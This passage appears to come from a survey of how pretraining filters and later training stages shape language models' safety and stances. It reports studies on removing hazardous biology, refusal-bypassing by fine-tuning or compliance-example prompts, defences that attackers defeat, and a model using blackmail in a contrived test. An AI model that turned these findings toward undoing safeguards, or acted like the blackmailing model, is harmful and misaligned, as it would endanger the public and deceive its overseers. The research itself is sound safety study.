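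Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. But with every reference corpus except ARC-Easy itself, the models' error in predicting the reference corpus fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca (a collection of AI-written answers) and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. For an ideal model, this error equals a constant plus KL(reference ‖ filtered data), so strict filtering had moved the data away from the reference corpus.

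This can happen because of the ratio. In this invented example, a loose filter keeps documents with a ratio of at least 2, and a strict one keeps those with at least 5.

| Kind of document | Share of web | Share of reference | Ratio | Share after loose filter | Share after strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 1% | 10% | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| Ordinary articles | 20% | 60% | 3 | 95% | 0% |
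| Casual posts | 79% | 30% | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

The strict filter keeps only the part of the reference corpus that is most unlike the web, so it removes ordinary articles even though they make up most of the corpus. The loose filter doesn't reproduce the reference corpus either, because the documents it keeps have the same relative proportions as on the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. They also tried a method that selects web text to match the whole reference corpus. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on this text predicted the corpus better than models trained on text chosen by the quality classifier, but were less accurate on ARC-Easy.

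Their most striking experiment tested whether a large supply of reference text would make filtering unnecessary:

1. They used OpenOrca as the reference corpus and selected the top 20% of the web data.
2. They treated this selection as a new reference corpus, large enough to train a model without repetition. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy.
3. They trained a second classifier with the new corpus as its reference and selected the top 1% of the web data. A model trained on this text under the same conditions reached 53.8%.

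Training on filtered text was therefore better than training on the reference corpus. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and they advise against using it to find a tiny "golden" subset. The experiment fits that advice less well, because the better model was trained on only the top 1%. It is stronger evidence that the benefit doesn't come from resemblance to the reference corpus than that the discarded text was bad.

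The score can also reflect accidental differences between the reference documents and the web examples. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier trained on them learned to score short documents higher. Changing the lengths of the reference documents did not remove this bias, but matching the web examples to them in length did. As with a steering vector, the result depends on the negative examples as much as the positive ones.

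The scores also do not form a general scale of quality. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on some middle-scoring text predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle-scoring text may be more varied.

### What this implies for hidden values

The experiment weakens the claim that filtering with Wikipedia gives a model Wikipedia's outlook. A filtered dataset may be quite unlike its reference corpus, so a developer can't infer a model's opinions or style from the choice of corpus. Later training can also change both.

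The reference corpus still affects whose text survives. The gardening posts score 0.09 whether the filter works by finding good text or removing bad text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison shows that using a different reference corpus can change both how much text about a group is removed and which group loses the most.

"Bad" text in these experiments also means only text whose removal raises scores on tests such as school science questions. No reference corpus in Nait Saada and colleagues' study was best on every test. KnowledgePile suited ARC-Easy, for example, while OpenOrca was closer to MMLU. Someone therefore has to decide which abilities matter before using test scores to choose a reference corpus. The tests did not measure how well a model understands dialects or represents different opinions, so a filter could improve every score while making the model less useful to some of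 the people whose writing it removed.

If much of the benefit comes from removing the worst text, a lighter filter may preserve most of that benefit. Longpre and colleagues' best average result came from removing only 9% of C4. Nait Saada and colleagues usually got higher accuracy from much stricter filters, but they started with a far larger dataset and mostly tested science questions. A developer could measure how much the additional exclusions improve performance by comparing a light and a strict filter on both general benchmarks and text from the groups most likely to be disadvantaged by filtering.

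## What counts as harmless text in safety filters

A quality filter selects text that resembles a sample of good text. A safety filter also needs examples of harmful text, and it treats any text that scores low enough as harmless. The people who write the scoring rules must decide how to score borderline text, because much of the web is not dangerous but is still unsuitable for young children. Safety filters can also discard text for reasons unrelated to safety, just as quality classifiers can discard text because of its dialect.

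### From a scoring prompt to a training set

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a filter for web text and used it to train language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), with a short reason for each score. They set some of these scores aside as the correct answers for testing their classifiers, so a classifier counted as accurate if it agreed with GPT-4o-mini.

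The scores depended on a prompt that described each level. For each level, the table gives some of the prompt's criteria and what the researchers did with the text.

| Score | Criteria in the prompt | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for everyone, including children | Kept as it was |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol, mild romance | Rewritten |
| 2 | Brief mentions of politics, religion or controversial topics; mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten |
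| 3 | Stereotypes; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

This scale mixes danger with suitability for children. Read literally, it gives a report on an election at least a 2 and a suicide-prevention page at least a 3, although neither helps anyone do harm. A dry paper on how a virus spreads between mammals might score 0. Under the prompt, a page also gets the highest score that applies, so one sentence can decide the score of a long page. The prompt's worked example is a complaint that the government is corrupt and should be overthrown, which gets a 4 for "illegal activity", though someone living under a dictatorship might score it differently.

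Maini and colleagues used two scorers to process a whole training corpus. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model given the same prompt, and the other was a classifier trained on the annotated examples. They gave each page the higher of the two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible, but this also wrongly flags more safe pages. If each scorer wrongly flagged 5% of safe pages and their errors were independent, taking the higher score would wrongly flag 9.75%.

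Other scorers the researchers tried were much worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the article jokes about the sun. A smaller version of Qwen gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The researchers chose neither model as a scorer, but they used the same Llama model to write the replacement text.

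Text was left unchanged only if it scored 0, the strictest possible threshold. For scores of 1 to 3, Llama rewrote the text for schoolchildren in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between a parent and a child. It was told to keep the ideas, explain why each sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the published opening of the new version, a child asks about an old postcard of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of history connected to racism. That opening omits the city and the date and adds trees not mentioned in the original. Rewriting can therefore lose facts, and it also gives the model an adult's opinion of them.

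For scores of 4 and 5, Llama wrote conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, then turned them into articles with a moral. Whoever wrote Llama's prompts decided which requests an assistant should refuse and what lesson to draw.

To test the result, Maini and colleagues gave each model the same later training, which included examples of refusals. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the researchers next trained the models on school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

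| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on text suitable for everyone was the least safe of the five. Maini and colleagues suggest that it didn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. The five-point gap from the unfiltered model could be partly chance, but the improvement in the later rows is much larger. Each of those rows adds material to the one before, so the experiment can't show whether the refusals would have worked as well without the rewritten text. It does show that the text a developer adds in place of the removed text can affect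 safety more than the removal does.

### Filters aimed at dangerous knowledge

Some filters target a narrow body of facts instead of everything unpleasant. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that also supplies forget and retain sets for unlearning. Their filter had two stages:

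1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from the benchmark's hazardous papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks.
2. A classifier read the remaining documents. Its hazardous examples came mainly from those papers and rewritten versions of them, and its harmless ones from the benchmark's general biology papers, texts on other subjects, and web pages labelled by Llama.

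When O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label the web pages, they told it to count borderline text as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. The classifier's threshold was also cautious, at 0.0105. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would imply that keeping a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. They settled on a value that removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, which contained extra scientific text. A threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. They did not derive the value by comparing the harms of the two errors.

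The filter removed some plainly harmless pages, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID and a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and acknowledge that their filters probably have many false positives.

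Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported it in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The table compares the two projects. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* used only the blocklist and removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms. The weak filter added the classifier in the last stage of training.

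| | *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | *Deep Ignorance*, weak filter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" |
| Documents removed, main stage | 8.42% | 8.42% | Not published |
| Documents removed, last stage | 9.36% | 4.96% | Not published |
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% to 35.4% | 43.0% to 34.0% | 33.7% to 30.8% |
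| Hazardous knowledge, options not shown | 36.3% to 24.4% | 36.3% to 26.8% | Not reported |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% to 43.2% | 44.9% to 44.8% | No significant drop |

Guessing scores 25% on the hazardous questions, so Anthropic's filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed roughly half of the advantage on multiple choice and nearly all of it when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The multiple-choice figures leave out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question. Removing almost twice as many documents in the last stage did not lower the multiple-choice score further.

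Both teams report little damage to benign subjects, but they had to decide which subjects were benign. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions and describe the effect as minor. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazardous questions. Leaving out dual-use subjects is defensible, but the results then don't cover the students and doctors most likely to notice a loss. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Their mathematics results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

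Chen and colleagues also had trouble finding realistic examples of harmless text. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ordinary science questions and used its answers as the harmless examples. For the harmful examples, they had a version of the model without its usual refusals answer WMDP questions. The classifier that best separated the two sets was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written description of harmful content. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, so a classifier that separates model-written answers well can still filter web text poorly.

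Replacement text can cause problems here too. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the last stage of training, hoping to make the correct facts harder for a model to learn. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the answers.

### How long the ignorance lasts

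Filtering is much harder to undo than unlearning, which a little further training can often reverse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given the best earlier safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. An attacker with enough hazardous text could presumably train for longer, but that text may be expensive to produce. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

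A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. O'Brien, who co-led the project, therefore says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

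Outsiders can rarely check how companies define harmless text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of an open-weight model's training data. It also quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, who calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

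Hacking is probably harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming and reasoning, which developers want their models to learn. If general ability improves enough, a filtered model could be better at hacking than its unfiltered predecessor. A developer who compared the filtered model only with an unfiltered version of the same model would miss that increase in risk. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute considers the misuse risk from open models' growing hacking skills "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can recall published weights.

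### Unsafe results from filtered data

Training only on safe data does not guarantee a safe model. In the clearest test of this, *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce violence, nudity and other unsafe content, and used an automated judge to check the resulting images.

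| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, but even with no flagged images in the training data, about one output in six was unsafe. Under a stricter definition of harmless, the researchers removed every image that any of four judges flagged. This discarded 14.7% of the collection instead of 1.2%, but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Errors by the judges probably don't explain the remaining unsafe outputs, because a majority of the judges not used for filtering called only 1% of the images left in the training data unsafe.

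Some of the remaining problem came from outside the filtered collection. The generator used a separate, pretrained component to interpret prompts, and replacing it with a version trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine what it has learned. A model trained on separate, harmless pictures of kitchen knives and frightened faces may be able to combine them in one image.

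The source of the training images also mattered. The main experiment used images made by other AI systems. When the model was trained on 1.5 million real web images, none flagged as unsafe, the rate of unsafe outputs was 23.1%, higher than with the synthetic collection containing 1.2% unsafe images. Two collections can therefore both pass as harmless and still produce quite different models. On the safe prompts, however, only about 1% of generated images were unsafe whatever the training data, so the choice would hardly affect ordinary users.

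Language models can also combine harmless pieces of text into something harmful. Some research suggests that a little toxic text in the pretraining data makes models easier to correct. O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Li and others (2025) in which harmful pretraining data sometimes led to safer models after later training. Like Maini and colleagues, Li and others suggest that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

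O'Brien and colleagues tested this further with two of the *Safety Pretraining* models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful answers, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both models are small, and the researchers warn against assuming the result holds for large ones.

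The researchers reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of what a model would need to learn it. Rudeness requires no special facts, and a model can form an insult from words that appear in harmless text. The distinction fits the results so far, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis. Hacking is harder to classify because it depends on precise knowledge that also appears in a lot of useful text.

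### Training text about AI

The same distinction matters for text about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive people or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They hope this would make models less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to try.

If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a filter might well keep a model from learning the details of a particular monitoring system, because those details are knowledge. But an inclination to deceive is a propensity, so removing every discussion of deception might achieve little, or leave a model that handles the subject badly, like the one trained only on text with a score of 0.

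Another concern is that discussion of misbehaving AI could help cause it. If stories and essays usually portray AI systems as treacherous, a model playing an AI system might behave treacherously too. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. O'Brien describes a plan to measure the amount of AI safety discussion in popular training datasets, then train models without it and see how their behaviour changes.

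Harmless text about AI is hard to define. A paper on detecting deception has to describe deception. A novel about a murderous computer may be a warning, and a company's cheerful account of its own assistant may be misleading. A filter that removed criticism of AI systems and kept the praise would teach a model a flattering description of itself, and might make it less useful to people who want help finding its faults. Including more descriptions of AI systems behaving well would avoid some of these losses, but someone would still have to define good behavior.

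### Ignorance or recognition

Some of these projects aim for a model that has never encountered the harmful material, and others aim for one that recognises the material and responds well to it.

The case for keeping a model ignorant is strongest when the danger lies in specific facts and the developer intends to publish the weights. A user who trains the model to stop refusing still can't get it to reveal a technique it never learned. This protection also doesn't depend on the model correctly judging who is asking. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute. The loss to legitimate users need not be permanent if the developer keeps control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research and open it only to trusted users, because the model can still use what it reads there.

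The argument for training models to recognise harmful material is that users will bring it to them anyway. A moderator needs help identifying threats, a historian may ask about lynchings, and a worried parent may paste in messages from a stranger. A model trained without such material may miss the danger or give a useless answer. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it. Filtering also offers little protection against harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, the models trained on text that discussed harmful subjects critically were the hardest to misuse.

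Recognition has a serious weakness, though, because the model still has the knowledge, and further training may remove its habit of responding well. Even with the best data mixture in the table from *Safety Pretraining*, one harmful request in five succeeded after some training on mathematics. *Safety Pretraining* reduced this to about 8% by also marking unsafe passages with a special token during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to contain the token. But someone who controls the weights can turn off the steering.

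A developer can choose different aims for different subjects. It could remove laboratory protocols for making a virus more transmissible but keep histories of biological weapons programmes, which explain why a request for such a protocol is alarming. This requires a filter that can tell the two apart, and a filter that discards an article about a cancelled basketball tournament is not precise enough. Developers can also add safeguards after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. The combination gave the best overall protection in their tests and stopped models from answering hazardous questions even when the prompt included the source. It failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and then supplied the source, as did every other defence they tried.

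## How one baseline passes into the next

Each baseline in a model's development depends on earlier ones. Developers train the base model on a filtered corpus, then use supervised fine-tuning to turn it into the SFT model, which usually serves as the reference model in preference training. They then treat the preference-trained model as the normal model when they compute a retain loss or a steering vector. Later stages can therefore preserve a skew that entered early.

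*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the problem. In its account of RLHF, the base model generates the examples that people judge, and reinforcement learning then adjusts that same model. The paper noted that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, though the exact cause was unclear. One possible cause was the choice of raters, because OpenAI had selected people who agreed with its researchers' judgements. Another was the instructions given to raters, but nobody had publicly studied the effect of those instructions.

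### One skew and three outcomes

Suppose people ask an assistant whether to take a better job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. In raw web text, half of the relevant passages favour the job and half favour staying. A quality filter keeps 30% of the passages that favour the job but only 20% of those that favour staying, perhaps because career advice reads more like the filter's reference corpus. Of the passages that remain, 60% favour the job. If the base model reproduces this proportion and the SFT examples never touch on the question, the SFT model also recommends the job 60% of the time.

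If preference training with a beta of 0.1 reaches the KL optimum, it multiplies the odds of recommending the job by exp(reward gap/0.1). The table shows how often the model recommends the job for three reward gaps.

| | Skew persists | Skew grows | Skew disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the job minus reward for staying | 0 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| SFT model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After preference training | 60% | 80% | 50% |
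| After unlearning, with a KL retain loss on advice questions | 60% | 80% | 50% |

In the middle column, the developer built the reward model from the same base model, so it inherited a slight preference for the job. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters favouring the job by only 52.5% to 47.5%. In the last column, 51% of raters favour staying, which is enough to cancel the skew. The retain loss then preserves whatever preference the model already has.

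SFT could also have removed the skew. A model trained on examples ideally matches their proportions, so if 30% of the SFT examples on this question had recommended the job, the SFT model would have recommended it 30% of the time, whatever the filter had done.

### How SFT and preference training move stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage of training after pretraining changes the opinions a model expresses. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, and then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed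 neutral.

SFT moved stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% resembled refusals, which the researchers trace to GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model behind those conversations. Training on WildChat thus passed that model's caution on to a Llama reference model.

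Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two standard datasets, changed stances less. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually express nearly the same stance, so they provide little signal for changing a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong. On three topics they report for UltraFeedback, the largest shift was 13 points with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO, and the last two exceed Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration.

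To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained models with the supportive response as chosen, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chosen stance for the smaller Llama model.

| SFT data and topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
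| WildChat, immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat, immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| WildChat, abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat, abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Oppose | +37 | +26 | −2 |
| Alpaca, abortion | Support | +11 | +41 | +14 |
| Alpaca, abortion | Oppose | +35 | +68 | +7 |

Preference training can overturn what SFT established. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO moves a model only part of the way toward a stance its reference model rarely takes. The abortion results are an exception: opposition rose by 90 points, so it must have started at 10% or less. Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that PPO largely preserves the SFT model's stances, but this holds after SFT on WildChat and not after SFT on Alpaca.

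However, the paper reports identical Alpaca shifts for Llama and Qwen on every topic, so at least one set is probably a mistake. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which alone might explain much of DPO's larger effect. SimPO has no reference model, yet it usually moved stances less than DPO did, so anchoring to a reference model can't be the only thing that keeps a model near its earlier opinions.

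### Reward models with inherited preferences

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether it keeps that language model's preferences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a dictionary from psychology to identify words about *agency*, such as "success", and words about *communion*, such as "love".

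For positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally called a medium effect. Both families favoured communion words in their ten best answers, but Gemma did so more strongly. On average, Gemma's ten included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

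The public models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With about 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it largely closed. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may have preserved its preferences too.

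Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the original language models, including versions that had only been pretrained. A skew can therefore enter KL-penalised training twice, through the reference model's probabilities and through the reward. Adjusting the penalty corrects only the skew from the reference model. However, the researchers tested one-word answers and did not train new policies with their reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

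### Pretraining effects that survive

O'Brien's planned experiment on text about AI has produced results on the same question. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a project O'Brien worked on, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

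Before later training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the one trained on filtered text 31%, the one with extra bad examples 51% and the one with extra good examples 9%. All four then received the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with extra good examples 9%. The model with extra bad examples, which had started above the ordinary one, ended below it. Tice and colleagues suggest, as others have about toxic text, that clear examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

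The 25-point difference after identical later training is hard to dismiss as noise, although the researchers could not afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds. The test was also a choice between two written options, which is very different from real behaviour.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its success rate is described as a failure rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A clustering score that runs from −1 to 1 was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random. Even the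 highest score indicates loose groups. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, which may have limited its influence, although fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. They asked the models what someone would say about a friend's disappointing cake, then estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and being kind. Training on HH-RLHF produced more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, but neither dataset made Qwen and Llama converge on most measures. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the lasting differences may not all come from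 pretraining.

There is less evidence about the last step in the chain. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject. An RMU retain loss, which holds activations at their original values, should preserve such a trace on the retain text. A steering vector should lose the part of the trace that its positive and negative examples share. Both are predictions from the formulas that the experiment did not test.

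### Does later training erase earlier choices?

Several results suggest that later training erases the effects of earlier baselines, in which case developers could concentrate on the last stage. SFT rapidly changed base models' stances, and DPO on sharply opposed responses changed them again. Enough preference data made the Llama and Gemma reward models converge. Later training also entirely removed the disadvantage of the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaving AI.

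In other results, the earlier baseline largely survived later training. Standard preference data left most stances near where SFT had put them, the Qwen reward models remained different, and a little pretraining text about well-behaved AI still had a large effect after SFT and DPO. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports something similar for much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT and compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and released versions behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other developers' models.

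Bhatia and colleagues find that SFT largely determines a model's stances, while Itzhak and colleagues find that pretraining matters more than instruction data. These findings are in some tension, but the two studies may have measured different behaviours. Instruction datasets contain many answers about politics, but probably few that would teach a model to ignore the framing of a medical statistic. If so, a training stage mainly overwrites the behaviour that its examples cover.

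With a KL penalty, how much of the reference model's skew carries over depends on beta. In the invented example, 60% of raters must prefer to stay to cancel the SFT model's 60% skew if beta is 1, but only 51% if beta is 0.1. Even a small beta removes a skew only when the preference data favor the opposite side, and standard datasets rarely do on political questions.

Training can also stop well short of the optimum. Bhatia and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 for PPO, so a reward gap of 0.2 would multiply the odds by about 55 at the optimum. Yet after WildChat, PPO moved the chosen stance on immigration and abortion by 8 points at most. A low learning rate may be one reason. Another may be that PPO learns only from sampled responses, and a model that nearly always answers neutrally produces few opinions to reward.

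In the paper's PPO experiment, a larger beta kept stances closer to the SFT model's, as the formula predicts. For DPO, the paper reports the opposite, with stances moving more at larger values. That conflicts with the DPO loss, in which a smaller beta lets preference pairs, including those with negative reference margins, influence training for longer. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to choosing beta for DPO.

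### Finding the stage responsible

A finished model's behaviour is not enough to identify the baseline that caused it. With a beta of 0.1, an assistant that recommends the job 80% of the time could be the result of a neutral reference model and a reward gap of 0.14, a 60% reference model and a gap of 0.1, or an 80% reference model and no gap. An assistant that recommends it half the time may have been neutral throughout, or a skew in the reference model may have cancelled an opposite skew in the reward. In the second case, changing either the reference model or the reward would expose the skew in the other.

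Removing suspicious training examples may not remove an unwanted trait either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an attempt to trace three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, using blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong. The team trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the open model Olmo's SFT data and varied which model wrote the responses.

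The date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's original data. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Prompts that led to role-play gave the same result for blackmail. The distress decreased when the prompts changed, but depended little on who wrote the responses. The model's three traits therefore had at least two kinds of source, and only deleting the obvious examples would have wrongly suggested that those examples were harmless.

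To vary one baseline at a time, researchers would need a default training sequence and variants that each replace one ingredient: the filter's reference corpus, the SFT examples, the frozen reference model or the reward model's starting model. They would have to keep the reference model separate from the starting weights, as Liu and colleagues did in their DPO experiment. All variants would need the same preference pairs, because pairs sampled from each new model would carry its skew into the data. The researchers would also have to measure the trait after every stage and repeat each stage with several seeds.

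They would then have to decide what to rebuild after a change. In the column where the skew grows, suppose the team replaces the filter with one that preserves the web's even split. The assistant's rate of recommending the job falls from 80% to 73% if the team keeps the old reward model, and to 50% if it builds a new one from the new base model. The first figure reflects only the filter's effect through the reference model, while the second reflects all of the filter's effects.

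The main obstacle is compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI processor, so two corpora with three seeds each would take about 120,000 hours before any later training. Repeated runs would need less compute if they shared one pretrained model and varied only the text at the end. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after SFT and DPO, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. But this design would test the effect of late additions, which may differ from that of a filter applied from the start.
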